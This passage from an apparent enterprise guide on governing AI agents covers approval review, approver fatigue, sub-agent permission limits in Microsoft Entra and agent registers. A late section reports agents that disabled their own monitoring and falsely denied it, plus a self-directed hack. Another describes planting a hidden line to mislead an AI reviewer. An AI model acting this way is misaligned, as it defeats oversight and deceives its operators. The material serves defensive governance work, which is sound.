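Amazon's new safeguards include "mandatory peer review for production access", meaning access to the live systems that customers use. The Stack noted that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers an agent's access. A colleague who reviews each engineer's role might notice that it is too broad, while one who reviews each change might notice that the agent is about to delete something. The December incident involved both problems, and a company that copies the rule has to decide which kind of review it means. Amazon's statement includes no figures on whether the review has prevented anything.

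Employees also told the Financial Times about a second incident involving an AI tool. Amazon called the claim that the incident affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that it had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

In March 2026 another dispute followed outages on Amazon's shopping site. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that senior engineers would have to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Amazon denied introducing this requirement, though it confirms the peer review it introduced after the Kiro outage. It said that only one of the outages involved an AI tool, which had given an engineer inaccurate advice based on an outdated internal wiki. Fortune (2026) reports that an early version of an internal document attributed a pattern of incidents to "GenAI-assisted changes", and that someone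 deleted the reference before the meeting where staff were to discuss the document. The Financial Times had seen both versions.

### Whether a second reviewer helps

Suppose each reviewer misses 20% of bad requests, and a rejection by either one is enough to stop an agent. If their mistakes are independent, both miss the same bad request only 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). If their mistakes tend to coincide, the chance is higher:

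chance that both miss = m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

Here m is the share of requests that each reviewer misses, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, from 0 for independent reviewers to 1 for reviewers who always miss the same requests. With m at 0.2 and ρ at 0.5, the result is 0.04 + 0.08, or 12%.

If a company receives 40 requests a week and one in ten is bad, one reviewer would let through about 42 bad agents a year. Two independent reviewers would let through about 8, and two reviewers whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 would let through about 25.

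Reviewers make the same mistakes when they rely on the same information. If two Amazon engineers had checked the advice against the same outdated wiki, both would probably have accepted it. A similar problem arises when two approvers read only the builder's summary, or when the second can see that the first has already approved the agent. It helps to give them different evidence, such as the agent's instructions for one and the exported access list for the other. But then only one reviewer can catch a fault that appears only in the access list, so both should check for the most serious faults.

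A second reviewer also stops more good agents. If each wrongly rejects 5% of good requests, two independent reviewers reject nearly 10%.

In *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, Schikora (2011) tested the four-eyes principle, which requires two people to make a decision together. 192 participants played ten rounds of a bribery game in fixed groups. One player could offer a bribe, and an official could reject it, keep it and do nothing, or keep it and return the favor. Returning the favor cost the official a little and harmed outsiders by more than the two players gained.

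In some groups, two officials had to agree. Each first chose separately. If they disagreed, they saw each other's choice and chose again. If they still disagreed, they could exchange messages for a minute. If they still could not agree, the honest choice took effect, so either official could veto a corrupt deal.

Corrupt deals succeeded 25% of the time with one official, 47% with two officials who each received the full bribe, and 42% with two who split it. If two officials had each accepted deals independently at the single official's rate, only about 6% would have succeeded. Pairs were better than individuals at keeping up a profitable exchange with the briber, and in their messages arguments for profit displaced concern for outsiders. Other laboratory experiments have given conflicting results, and at least one found that a second official reduced corruption.

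Approvers normally aren't bribed to accept an agent, and Schikora paid participants only about €14 on average, so the percentages don't apply to a finance department. The closest match would be two approvers whose bonuses both depend on getting agents into use. The experiment still shows that a veto is not enough when its holder can be talked out of using it. A company can have approvers record their decisions before discussing a request, and can change who works with whom.

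A second reviewer may also make the first less careful. Sagan's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) warns that adding guards at nuclear sites can increase the risks they are meant to reduce, partly because guards may shirk when they rely on one another. In Sagan's illustration, one guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn replied in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004) that the result depends on how strongly people affect one another, for which no public data existed. He tried milder assumptions, in which each additional guard multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85 or 0.95.

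The table shows the chance that at least one reviewer catches a bad request under these three assumptions, if the reviewers' mistakes are otherwise independent.

| Reviewers | Subtract 15 points each time | Multiply by 0.85 each time | Multiply by 0.95 each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
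| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

A second reviewer helps under all three assumptions, but a third reviewer makes things slightly worse under Sagan's. Two reviewers would do worse than one only if they shirked severely. If a reviewer working alone catches 80% of bad requests, two independent reviewers do better as long as each catches more than about 55%.

This supports the earlier tiers, which require one approver for agents that write to business records and two for agents that can move money. A third or fourth signature is harder to justify, partly because a builder who expects so many checks may test less carefully.

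### Approval fatigue

A miss rate of 20% may be optimistic. The nearest evidence from ordinary office work comes from access reviews, in which managers periodically confirm or remove their staff's permissions. In *Digital Nudges for Access Reviews*, Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues (2024) asked ten experts how much access in medium and large organizations was excessive, and the average estimate was 22.8%. They also cite a case study of an organization whose reviewers removed only 1.2% of the permissions they checked. If the experts' estimate held for that organization, its reviewers missed about 95% of the excess. The estimate may not hold there, but the reviewers would have missed most of the excess even if the true share were much lower.

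Incentives partly explain this, because managers hear within hours if they remove a permission that someone needs, but may never hear about an unnecessary one they confirm. *To authorize or not authorize* (Jaferian et al., 2014) reports several other reasons from interviews, including the number of permissions, their technical complexity and how often reviews take place.

Better software has improved reviewers' speed more than their accuracy. The same paper compared a new review screen with two commercial systems in a study of 340 people. The new screen made reviewers more efficient in five of seven tasks, but more accurate in only one and less accurate in another.

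Baumer and colleagues had 102 participants, mostly students of business computing and IT security, review access for a fictional marketing department. The software preselected "accept" for some participants, "reject" for others and nothing for the rest. The preselected answers saved participants time and changed how much access they removed, but Baumer and colleagues concluded that preselection was not enough to improve the overall quality of decisions. An approval form for agents should at least not preselect "approve".

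Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are probably safe, so this figure alone does not prove that users are careless.

Anthropic ran a test with 1,053 paid testers who knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

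If two approvers were each this inattentive, about 75% of bad requests would get past both of them even if their mistakes were independent, so adding a second inattentive approver helps little.

This evidence is indirect. A Claude Code user approves one step of a task they started and want to finish, whereas an approver judges someone else's agent, usually with more time and responsibility for the outcome. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, so they had no code of their own to lose. Anthropic also used the results to promote a product, an automated check that blocked 89% of the same commands.

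Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before it starts work, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Users must reject some plans over taste rather than safety, but they do seem to examine one complete proposal more closely than a stream of small ones. NIST's identity specialists likewise mention approved "flight plans" for agents' actions as a way to reduce fatigue. A request to approve a whole agent is more like a plan than an individual permission request, so approvers will probably examine it more closely, unless the company sends them dozens a day.

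Twenty-five percent of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips all permission requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this as one way users deal with the constant clicking. Company approvers can do much the same by giving a busy team standing permission to publish. If a standing permission is necessary, it should cover a specific template with fixed tools and access, so the builder can change only harmless details.

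### How long approval takes

Approvers also get careless when they fall behind, and a queue can grow surprisingly fast. In the simplest model, requests arrive at random, one reviewer or team handles them in order, and the time for each review varies at random around an average. The average time from submission to decision is

T = 1 / (μ − λ)

where μ is the number of requests the team can handle per week and λ is the number that arrive. Suppose the team can handle 50. If 40 arrive each week, the average time is 0.1 week, or half a working day. If 48 arrive, it is 0.5 week, or two and a half working days. A 20% increase in requests makes the wait five times as long. At 50 or more, the queue keeps growing.

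For the company with 2,000 staff, 48 requests a week is about one for every 42 employees. That seems plausible now that Microsoft lets every employee create agent blueprints by default.

Two approvals in a row, each with the same capacity, double the average wait, to a full day at 40 requests and a full week at 48. If both approvers get the request at the same time, the wait is shorter and neither sees the other's decision before making their own, but both may spend time on a request that one of them would have rejected.

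Resubmitted requests add to the load. If approvers send back a fifth of all submissions and builders resubmit every one, 40 new requests a week become 50 reviews, and the team has no spare capacity. Approvers can clear the backlog by sending fewer requests back, and nobody will complain if they do, so a manager who rewards them only for speed encourages them to approve everything.

The model is crude, since real requests arrive in bursts, for instance after a training course, and a payment agent takes longer to review than a meeting-notes agent. But it gives a practical rule, to plan for requests to fill about 80% of review capacity. When requests go above that, the company can have software return incomplete ones before a person sees them, let low-tier agents skip the queue, or add reviewers. Long waits also give builders a reason to avoid the process.

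### Detecting rubber-stamping

Rubber-stamping means approving requests without properly examining them. Rejection rates and review times, which the approval software usually records, give a first indication of it. An approver who took 40 seconds to approve an agent with six pages of instructions can't have read them in that time, though someone may have discussed the request with the approver beforehand.

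Neither measure is enough by itself. A low rejection rate may mean that builders have learned to write good requests, and an approver can leave a window open for half an hour while doing something else. The company should randomly assign requests of the same tier so that rejection rates are comparable across approvers. It should also look at how decisions change during a long session, since Anthropic's testers became less careful as the requests added up.

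An organization can measure what its approvers miss by planting faulty requests. Someone outside the approval team writes a realistic request with a known fault, such as a request to let an agent change bank details when it only needs to read invoices. Approvers know that some requests are planted but not which ones. The software must never let a planted agent go live, even if everyone approves it.

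Bunn recommended something similar for nuclear guards. Mock attackers already tested the guards, but Bunn wanted teams independent of the guard force to design exercises that would also show how the number of guards affected performance. Bunn noted that guards always knew when they were being tested, which made the tests less realistic. A company can avoid that problem more easily because a planted request looks like any other.

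The invented figures below show how the three measures work together for approvers who each received 130 real requests and six planted ones in a quarter.

| Approver | Real requests sent back | Median review time | Planted faults caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14% | 35 minutes | 5 of 6 |
| B | 2% | 4 minutes | 1 of 6 |
| C | 3% | 30 minutes | 6 of 6 |

Approver C rejects almost as few agents as B but catches every planted fault. Perhaps C phones builders and gets problems fixed before deciding. B is probably rubber-stamping, because an approver who normally catches 80% of faults would catch one or none out of six only about once in 600 tries. Before blaming B, the manager should check whether B has time to do the job properly.

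A company needs more planted requests to show that approval works well. If the team catches all of 59 randomly chosen faults, the company can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 5%, because a team that missed 5% of faults would have only about a 4.8% chance (0.95⁵⁹) of catching them all. Catching all of 20 would support only a miss rate below about 14%. If the team misses one of the 59, the limit rises to almost 8%. Supporting a 5% limit while allowing one miss would take 93 planted requests.

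Reaching 59 planted requests takes more than a year at one a week. Planting two a week would halve the time and add 5% to the workload of a team that handles 40 requests a week. The result applies to the team as a whole, and it becomes out of date if the approvers or the kinds of agents change much during the test.

If two approvers review the same planted requests separately, the company can also measure how much their mistakes overlap. Suppose each approver misses 20 out of 100. If 4 of those misses are on the same requests, their mistakes look independent. With 12 shared misses, the correlation is 0.5, and the company should look for a shared cause, such as a checklist that leaves out the agent's triggers.

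The 5% limit applies only to faults like the planted ones. A team that catches every excessive permission may still miss a vague instruction if no planted request contained one. When someone finds a real fault after approval, the company should add that kind of fault to the next set of planted requests.

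## When agents create or approve other agents

In the examples so far, a person has built every agent, and other people have granted its access and approved it. Software can do these jobs too. If 600 invoices arrive on the last day of the month, the invoice agent could start helper agents to process them in parallel. A program could create a copy of the agent for a new office, and an AI model could review the request for the copy.

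### Helpers, copies and new agents

| | Example | What remains afterwards | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helper | A process that reads one long invoice and returns the total | Only its log | Software, within limits that people approved |
| Copy | An agent identity for a fourth office, made from the invoice agent's blueprint | An account with the same design and a different mailbox | Software, if people approved copies in advance |
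| New agent | An agent that chases suppliers for missing order numbers | An account with its own purpose, tools and access | People, through the full process |

A sub-agent often works under the identity of the agent that created it, so the logs may not show which of them did what. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies warn that operators can't always see when an agent starts sub-agents or passes work down a long chain of agents.

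The company should treat a helper as a lasting agent if any credential, schedule or permission would remain after its parent stopped. This test is safer than relying on the builder's label, because a "helper" with its own trigger may still be running next month.

### Why people cannot approve each one

If the invoice agent handles 120 invoices an hour and starts three helpers for each, it would make 360 approval requests an hour. The approval team in the previous section could handle 50 a week, so the agent would use up the team's weekly capacity in just over eight minutes. Each helper would also wait far longer for approval than its work would take.

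Adding approvers wouldn't solve this. The requests would look almost identical, and Anthropic's testers caught only about 5% of dangerous commands after 50 or more requests. The team would soon start approving helpers in batches without having examined what the helpers had in common.

### Approving a class

The alternative is to examine the whole class once, properly. People approve a template and its limits, and software checks each new instance against them. An approval for the invoice agent's helpers might look like this:

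| Item | Limit |
|---|---|
| Design | One exact version of the instructions, model and tools |
| Permissions | Read the invoice and purchase order that the parent assigns |
| Who may start one | The invoice agent |
| Number | 20 at a time and 2,000 a day |
| Lifetime | 10 minutes, and never beyond the parent's task |
| Further helpers | None |

The software blocks anything outside these limits, and a builder who needs to exceed them or changes the template has to go back to the approvers. Surapani and colleagues also recommend a new approval or narrower access when an agent gains a tool, when a tool's description changes, or when the agent delegates to a sub-agent. Any of these can expand what an agent can do without anyone deploying new code.

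Copies of an agent usually differ, for example in which mailbox they read. The approver should list the permitted mailboxes by name. If the approver writes only "an office mailbox", someone could use that approval to create a copy that reads the personnel department's mail.

Class approval makes a mistake more harmful, because every copy has the same fault. The approver should therefore consider the worst that all the copies could do together. If 250 agents could each pay out $500 a day, the class could pay out $125,000 a day, so it may need a stricter tier than a single agent would.

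### What one approval allows in Microsoft Entra

Microsoft's blueprints work much like class approval. When a blueprint principal appears in a company's tenant, Microsoft automatically gives it the AgentIdentity.CreateAsManager permission. The principal can then create agent identities, and change or delete the ones it created, without anyone's approval. Administrators can't revoke this permission separately, so to stop the principal from creating agents, they have to disable the principal or remove it from the tenant.

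Software can create agent identities without a person present. Microsoft's *Create agent identities in agent identity platform* describes building a web service to create them automatically "at scale".

Microsoft's list of creation channels gives a maximum of 250 agent identities for each principal. According to Microsoft's FAQ, this limit applies only to other companies' platforms, and only when their programs act on their own authority. It doesn't apply to requests made on behalf of a signed-in user, or to Microsoft's own Copilot Studio and Foundry.

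The limit also applies only to how many identities exist at once. A deleted identity counts toward the 250 until Microsoft permanently removes it, normally after 30 days, so a program that kept deleting and replacing its agents could create about 3,000 a year. During the product's preview, Microsoft listed a limit of 250 blueprints per tenant for outside platforms acting on their own authority, which would allow 62,500 agent identities in total.

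Suppose the company accepts a supplier's invoice agent, and an administrator gives the agent's blueprint principal permission to read mail. The table shows what those two decisions authorize.

| Later event | Does anyone have to approve it? |
|---|---|
| The supplier's software creates an agent identity, up to the limit | No |
| The new agent receives permission to read mail | No, if the blueprint lists the mail system as inheritable |
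| Every agent receives another permission on the same system | Yes, but one grant to the principal covers them all |
| One agent receives a permission of its own | Yes, an administrator grants it to that agent |
| The supplier's software creates user accounts for its agents | Yes, an administrator must first give the principal a separate permission, which administrators can revoke |

For each system, Microsoft lets a company choose whether agents inherit all of the principal's permissions or none, with separate settings for delegated and application permissions. The company therefore can't give the principal two application permissions for mail and let its agents inherit only one.

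The list of permissions an administrator sees when first reviewing a blueprint may also be incomplete. The developer can later request a permission that isn't on the list, and if an administrator consents, every agent created from the blueprint can inherit it. An approver should check the permissions the principal has, as well as those the developer declared.

A limit of 250 doesn't help an approver assess risk. A company that needs three invoice agents, one for each of its three offices, should set its own limit of three. Microsoft says the audit log records each creation as an action by the blueprint principal, so the company could have software monitor the log, disable the principal and alert the operations team as soon as a fourth agent appears.

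Microsoft's bans on agents holding certain powerful roles are also too loose for this purpose. Datadog Security Labs found that agents can still hold roles such as Exchange Administrator, which manages the company's mail system, so the company has to set a much stricter limit on its invoice agents' permissions.

Class approval also works only if the members of the class are alike. According to Microsoft's *App registration, agent identities, and authentication for Copilot Studio*, a blueprint principal that Microsoft owns creates the identities for agents built in Copilot Studio. Nobody in the customer's tenant, including its administrators, can get a token for one of those identities. This prevents an employee from adding a secret and signing in as the agent, as a blueprint's owner otherwise could. But employees build many kinds of agents in Copilot Studio, so accepting Microsoft's blueprint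 doesn't replace reviewing the agents.

### What disabling a blueprint does

Disabling a blueprint stops all its agents from signing in. If the agents have only one permission too many, an administrator can instead revoke it from all of them in one action, according to Microsoft.

An agent that received a token just before the shutdown might be able to use it until it expires. The company should test this by disabling the blueprint while an agent is working and timing how long the agent continues.

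Disabling leaves the accounts in place, so investigators can still examine them. Deleting the blueprint starts a background cleanup that may take hours or days to reach the individual agents. After the cleanup, an administrator has to restore the agents one at a time.

Disabling a blueprint can also affect more agents than an administrator expects. If several companies use the blueprint, its publisher can disable it in all their tenants, and the *Microsoft Entra Agent ID* tracker records a warning that this can make agents in other tenants fail. But disabling a blueprint won't stop an agent made from a different one, even if a disabled agent created it. To find such an agent, the company needs a record of which agent created each agent.

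### Keeping a child within its parent's authority

When one agent creates another, the following rule prevents the child from gaining extra authority:

child's permissions ⊆ parent's permissions ∩ approved ceiling

A child agent may have a permission only if its parent agent has it and the people who approved the child's class allowed it. If the company checked only the parent's permissions, the invoice agent could let a helper draft payments when the helper only needs to read. If the company checked only what the approvers allowed, an agent that can only read could create one that drafts payments and then tell it what to draft.

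Surapani and colleagues trace such a failure. A user asks an agent to summarize invoices, and one message contains a request for a payment. The agent forwards that request to a finance sub-agent without passing on the read-only limit. The credential is valid, so the payment system pays. The containment rule would have limited the sub-agent to reading data for that task.

Entra doesn't enforce this rule. An administrator can give one agent a permission that its blueprint principal lacks, so the company itself has to compare each proposed grant with the approved ceiling.

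Limiting each child agent to its parent's authority does not cap the children's total spending. An agent with a daily limit of $10,000 could create ten children with the same limit, and together they could spend $100,000 a day. The parent should have to divide its limit among its children instead of giving each one the full amount.

The check should also run whenever a child agent uses a permission, because the parent may have lost that permission since creating the child. Surapani and colleagues note that a request may be valid as the first step of a task but not as the fiftieth.

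Ordinary software outside the agents should enforce the rule, because a model may ignore an instruction in its prompt. One possible tool is a macaroon, a token whose holder can add restrictions before passing it on but can't remove any. The invoice agent could limit a helper's token to one invoice and five minutes. Surapani and colleagues describe versions designed for agents as early proposals. These will work only if the receiving systems understand the restrictions.

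### Limits on depth, number and lifetime

If every agent may create b children, and the chain may continue for d levels, the number of descendants can reach

b + b² + … + bᵈ

If an agent creates ten others, and each of those creates ten more, there will be 10 new agents after one level, 110 after two and 1,110 after three. A company that limits only how many agents each one can create could still end up with far more than it expected, so it should also cap the total.

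Giving an agent a short lifetime does little to limit it if it can create its own replacement. An agent that expires after an hour could start a new one in the 59th minute, and the new one could do the same. Every descendant should therefore expire no later than the task that started the chain.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that any delegation by agents without prior approval have an expiry timer and a recorded chain of grants. Each record could list the parent, the child, the permissions, the template version, the task and the expiry time. Someone investigating a wrong payment draft could then trace it from the helper to the invoice agent, and then to the people who approved the template. Because work can branch and merge, a record must be able to show that a child received permissions from two agents. None of the agents should be able to edit the records.

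### A three-level example

Suppose the company lets the invoice agent email suppliers about invoices that don't match. The agent can now read invoices and supplier records, draft payments and email suppliers, and these permissions are also the ceiling for its descendants. It creates a query agent to deal with mismatches, and the query agent starts helpers.

| Level | Agent | Permission requested | Result |
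|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Invoice agent | Read invoices and supplier records, draft payments, email suppliers | People approved it |
| 2 | Query agent | Read invoices and supplier records, email suppliers | Allowed |
| 2 | Query agent | Edit bank details | Refused, because the invoice agent lacks it and the ceiling excludes it |
| 3 | Lookup helper | Read supplier records | Allowed |
| 3 | Email helper | Email suppliers | Allowed |
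| 3 | Payment helper | Draft payments | Refused, because the query agent lacks it |

The two helpers that passed can still do harm together. A fraudster posing as a supplier sends an invoice with the wrong price and asks the company to confirm which bank account it has on file. The lookup helper returns the account number to the query agent. The query agent gives it to the email helper, which sends it to the fraudster.

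Every step was within the agents' permissions, but the company had given them access to supplier records to check invoices, not to disclose their contents to outsiders. The containment rule can't catch this, because the invoice agent had both permissions from the start.

Surapani and colleagues mention a similar pair of actions, reading a sensitive file and then sending an email, and argue that a check on the email should take the file reading into account. The company could hold any email that follows a supplier lookup until a clerk has read it. A simpler fix would be to give the email helper a standard message in which it can fill in only the invoice number and disputed amount.

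### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

These limits work only if agents can't change them. In October 2026, OpenAI reported two cases in which its agents weakened the monitoring of their own work.

According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), one agent turned off automatic alerts to OpenAI's security team on 3 October while working on a repair. It treated an earlier instruction not to send messages during a search of the company's chat history as a reason to suppress the alerts. On 6 October, OpenAI discovered a second case, in which an agent that was moving a program removed its monitor to match another version of the code, then falsely told the user that it had not.

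Both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards, but took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them. OpenAI suggested this could be "benign" over-persistence, but said it had no satisfying explanation yet. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off. The two cases happened during internal coding work, and OpenAI did not consider them its most severe, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026).

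These cases don't show how often agents do this, but each agent could change the system that was monitoring it. The earlier rule that nobody may both grant access and monitor its use is meant to prevent this among people. For agents, the Australian Signals Directorate recommends environments where they can't write to logs. A company should protect its alert settings in the same way and require a person to approve any change to monitoring code. The false denial is also a reason to check the monitor directly instead of asking the agent about it.

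Agents can also get access that nobody granted. According to ABC News, OpenAI announced earlier in 2026 that its models had carried out a self-directed hack into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A containment rule covers only the permissions a system grants, so a company also has to restrict which networks and systems its agents can reach.

### Whether an AI reviewer can be the second person

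An AI reviewer could easily handle 360 requests an hour without fatigue setting in after the first 50. In Anthropic's test, an automated check stopped far more of the dangerous commands than the human testers did, though it evaluated single commands rather than whole agents.

The six agencies accept approval by several agents for moderate-stakes actions. They also suggest having a second agent check new tasks against company policy before the tasks run.

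An AI reviewer may make the same mistakes as the builder's tools. If the model reviewing an agent's instructions also helped the builder write them, it may not flag a vague line. A second reviewer adds nothing if it always misses the same problems as the first. Using a different model should reduce the overlap, though the two may still share some weaknesses.

Someone seeking approval can also use the request to manipulate the reviewer, since much of its text is instructions for an AI model. They might include a hidden line saying that the security team has already cleared the agent. Ordinary persuasion may also work, since the agencies warn that agents are more likely to choose tools with persuasive descriptions.

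A dishonest builder could keep rewording a request until an AI reviewer accepted it. A human reviewer would probably get suspicious of repeated attempts, and a builder who asks a colleague to overlook a fault risks being reported. Much of the deterrent effect of separation of duties comes from that risk. To preserve some of that effect, the company should log every attempt and alert a person to repeated ones.

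A model may respond differently to identical requests, which weakens the argument that AI review is consistent. An ordinary program is better for checks with a definite answer, such as whether a child agent's permissions are within the ceiling.

A company can question human approvers about their decisions, and those approvers have jobs and reputations to protect. With an AI reviewer, responsibility falls on whoever chose and configured it. If the person who builds an agent can also edit the reviewer's instructions, that person effectively controls both building and approval. Surapani and colleagues argue that a model's output should inform an authorization decision but should not be the decision itself.

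A company could sensibly let an AI reviewer reject requests or refer them to a person, without counting its approval in place of the second person's. A wrong rejection delays the builder, who can appeal. Human approvers should record their own decision before they see the AI reviewer's findings, because otherwise they may simply agree with them. Individual helper agents don't need review by a person or an AI, because people have already approved their class and ordinary software enforces its limits.

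The ten-person firm is a harder case because it may have nobody else who understands the agent. An AI reviewer from a different supplier would be better than a director who signs without reading. The firm should still record that only one person reviewed the agent, and keep the daily payment cap and the bank's requirement that a director release each payment.

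## Registering agents, renewing approvals and retiring agents

An approver judges one version of an agent on one day, but the agent may then run for years while its instructions change, its sponsor leaves and other agents begin to depend on it. The agent register, the organization's authoritative list of its agents, records each approval so that someone can check the running agent against what was approved.

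### What the register records

The company's entry for the invoice agent at its head office might look like this:

| Field | Entry | Who or what fills it in |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Number 147, invoice agent, head office | Register software |
| Identity | ID of its agent identity and of its blueprint | Export from Entra |
| Purpose | Match invoices to purchase orders and draft payments | Sponsor |
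| Sponsors | Head of accounts payable and deputy | Sponsor, after a conflict check |
| Owners | Two members of the operations team | Export from Entra |
| Builder | Finance systems analyst | Approval software |
| Access granted by | Mail administrator, finance systems manager | Access request records |
| Approved by | Finance controller, 2 November 2026, "Business records" tier | Approval software |
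| Approved version | Instructions, model and tools, with a fingerprint of each | Approval software |
| Access | Read one mailbox and purchase orders, draft payments; ends 2 May 2027 | Exports from Entra and the finance system |
| Credentials | ID of each valid certificate, never the secret itself | Export from Entra |
| Connected agents | Starts up to 20 helpers; a cash forecast agent reads its drafts | Operations team |
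| Status | Live, next review due 2 April 2027 | Register software |

A fingerprint is a short code that software calculates from a text or file. Changing a single character changes the code, so anyone can check whether the agent's current instructions are the ones the finance controller read.

The last column matters because a builder who can edit the entry can rewrite the approval. Suppose the analyst gives the agent a new tool in January and adds it to the approved version in the register. A reviewer who compares the agent with the register in February will find that they match. The analyst should therefore be able to propose changes to the entry but not make them.

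The register's administrator could make the same false change, so that person shouldn't build, permission or approve agents, and every edit should go into a log that the administrator can't alter. Nobody should be able to delete an entry. When an agent retires, the operations team closes its entry and keeps the history.

Entra's list of agents can't replace this record. Microsoft describes a page for each agent with its name, description, status, owners, sponsors, permissions and sign-in logs, but doesn't mention a field for who approved the agent or which version they approved.

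### What counts as one agent

Suppose the company runs its invoice agent in three offices. All three agents come from one blueprint, and on the last day of the month each has 20 helpers running.

| What the company counts | Total | What the total is useful for |
|---|---|---|
| Templates | 1 | Planning reviews of the design |
| Agent identities | 3 | Checking access and comparing the register with live systems |
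| Running instances | 63 | Estimating costs and noticing runaway creation |

A manager could report one agent, an administrator three and an engineer 63, and all would be right because they count different things. If the register counted templates while Entra counted identities, the company would wrongly conclude that two agents were missing.

One registry entry per agent identity works best, because administrators grant access to identities and can switch them off individually. Each entry can link to a shared template entry, so approvers only have to review the common design once. Helper agents that leave nothing behind can be logged without their own registry entries.

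The link is valid only while the copies have the same software, tools and policies. In Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture*, agents that run identical software but have different tools or policies count as different operational identities. If only one office's invoice agent could email suppliers, it would need its own approval.

### Comparing the register with live systems

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend periodically reconciling the register with the agents that are live. The company exports every agent's identity from its systems, then checks that each identity appears in the register and that each register entry matches a live identity.

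| | Number |
|---|---|
| Register entries | 200 |
| Live identities | 230 |
| Matches | 185 |
| Entries with no live agent | 200 − 185 = 15 |
| Live agents with no entry | 230 − 185 = 45 |

Comparing only the totals would suggest that 30 agents are missing from the register. Matching agents to entries individually reveals 60 discrepancies, made up of 45 unregistered agents and 15 outdated entries that partly offset them in the totals. About one in five live agents has no approval on file.

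Some discrepancies may be the same agent listed under two identities. The *Microsoft Entra Agent ID* tracker records that Microsoft began moving older Copilot Studio agents to Entra agent identities in August 2026, at first only when customers opted in, then automatically from September. If the register has only an agent's old identity, the agent could appear on both lists. If this explains six of the 15 entries, the company has nine entries to close, 39 agents to investigate, and six entries to update once someone has checked that only the identity changed.

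The company should match agents by ID, not by name, because an unapproved agent can have the same name as an approved one.

A match shows only that the agent is in both the register and the exported data. If 12 of the 185 matched agents have permissions that their entries don't mention, only 173 of the 230 live agents, or 75%, have both an entry and the access that someone approved. The comparison also misses agents outside the systems the company exported from.

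### Blocking unregistered agents

The six agencies also recommend denying access to any agent or cryptographic key that isn't in the register. Checking keys as well as agents would catch a blueprint owner who adds a secret after approval, because the new secret wouldn't be in the register even though the agent is.

In Entra, a company can do part of this with Conditional Access. The company's approval software marks each approved agent with a custom attribute, and a policy blocks agent identities without the mark. Anyone who can set the mark can in effect approve an agent, so builders and ordinary administrators shouldn't be able to set it. The policy checks only the mark, so the company still has to compare each agent's keys with the register separately.

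Blocking all 45 unregistered agents on the first day would stop any that staff depend on. According to the tracker, Microsoft recommends starting blocking policies in report-only mode, in which Entra records what it would have blocked. The company could immediately disable any unregistered agent that can move money and give the owners of the others two weeks to apply for approval.

Once agents need a register entry to run, a fault in the register can stop approved agents too. *Agent Registry API transition to Agent 365* (2026) gave customers about six weeks' notice that Microsoft would retire an older registration interface on 15 June. Agents registered only through that interface would stop working unless someone registered them again. A company that builds its own system to block unregistered agents should decide in advance what happens to agents when the register is unavailable. The invoice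 agent can wait, because the mail will still be there, but an agent that answers urgent customer calls may need to keep running on the last good copy of the register.

### Why a company has several registers that disagree

Each product lists the agents it can see. Until May 2026, Entra had a registry page and the Microsoft 365 administration website had another list. Microsoft then replaced the Entra page with Agent 365, its product for managing agents. Microsoft's *Simplifying agent management with Agent 365* (2026) called Agent 365 the "single source of truth".

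There are still two lists of agents, one in Entra and one in Agent 365. Microsoft says Entra shows only agents with an Entra agent identity, while Agent 365 also shows agents without one, including those from other suppliers. But some older blueprints may not appear in Agent 365 until someone registers them, so either list could include agents that are missing from the other.

Agent 365 can import agents from Amazon Bedrock, Google Vertex AI, Salesforce and Databricks. Microsoft (2026) planned to make this feature generally available in July, but its documentation still describes a preview in which an administrator starts each import by hand. If a developer builds an agent on Bedrock the day after an import, it won't appear in Agent 365 until the next one.

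The import also needs powerful credentials. For Bedrock, Microsoft asks for a key with permission to run and delete agents as well as list them. For Databricks, it asks for an account with administrator access to the workspace. Anyone who stole the Bedrock key could run the company's agents without using Agent 365. The company should test whether the import works with read-only permissions and list these connections in its access map.

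Ping Identity's *Agent Governance* describes another way to build a register, using a product that imports agents from several platforms through ready-made connectors. Customers can load other agents from files. The product compares each agent's identifier with those already registered to avoid duplicates. Customers also have to install a separate collector to import agents' tools and permissions. Without it, the product imports little more than each agent's name, ID and owner.

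When Ping Identity's product finds an agent that isn't on file, the recommended setting creates an entry for it. This would remove the 45 unregistered agents from the comparison, because every live agent would now have an entry. The company should label an imported entry "found, not approved" until an approver has made a decision, and shouldn't count it as a match.

The company can use these products as inventories of what exists and keep its own register of approvals in one place, even if that is only a well-protected database.

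Surveys differ on how complete such records are. Security Magazine reports that 65% of organizations in one survey had all their AI identities in a formal system and 6% did not track them at all. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey sponsored by Oasis Security, which sells identity security software, more than 16% did not track the creation of new AI-related identities. The surveys asked different questions, and organizations that answered "all" could only count the identities they knew about.

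### Changes that void an approval

An approval should lapse when a change could affect what the agent does, what it can reach or who can use it. The table applies this to the invoice agent.

| Change | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| New tool, such as sending email | Approval void | The agent can do something the approver never considered |
| Wider data, such as a second mailbox | Approval void | More sensitive text, and perhaps more strangers who can write to it |
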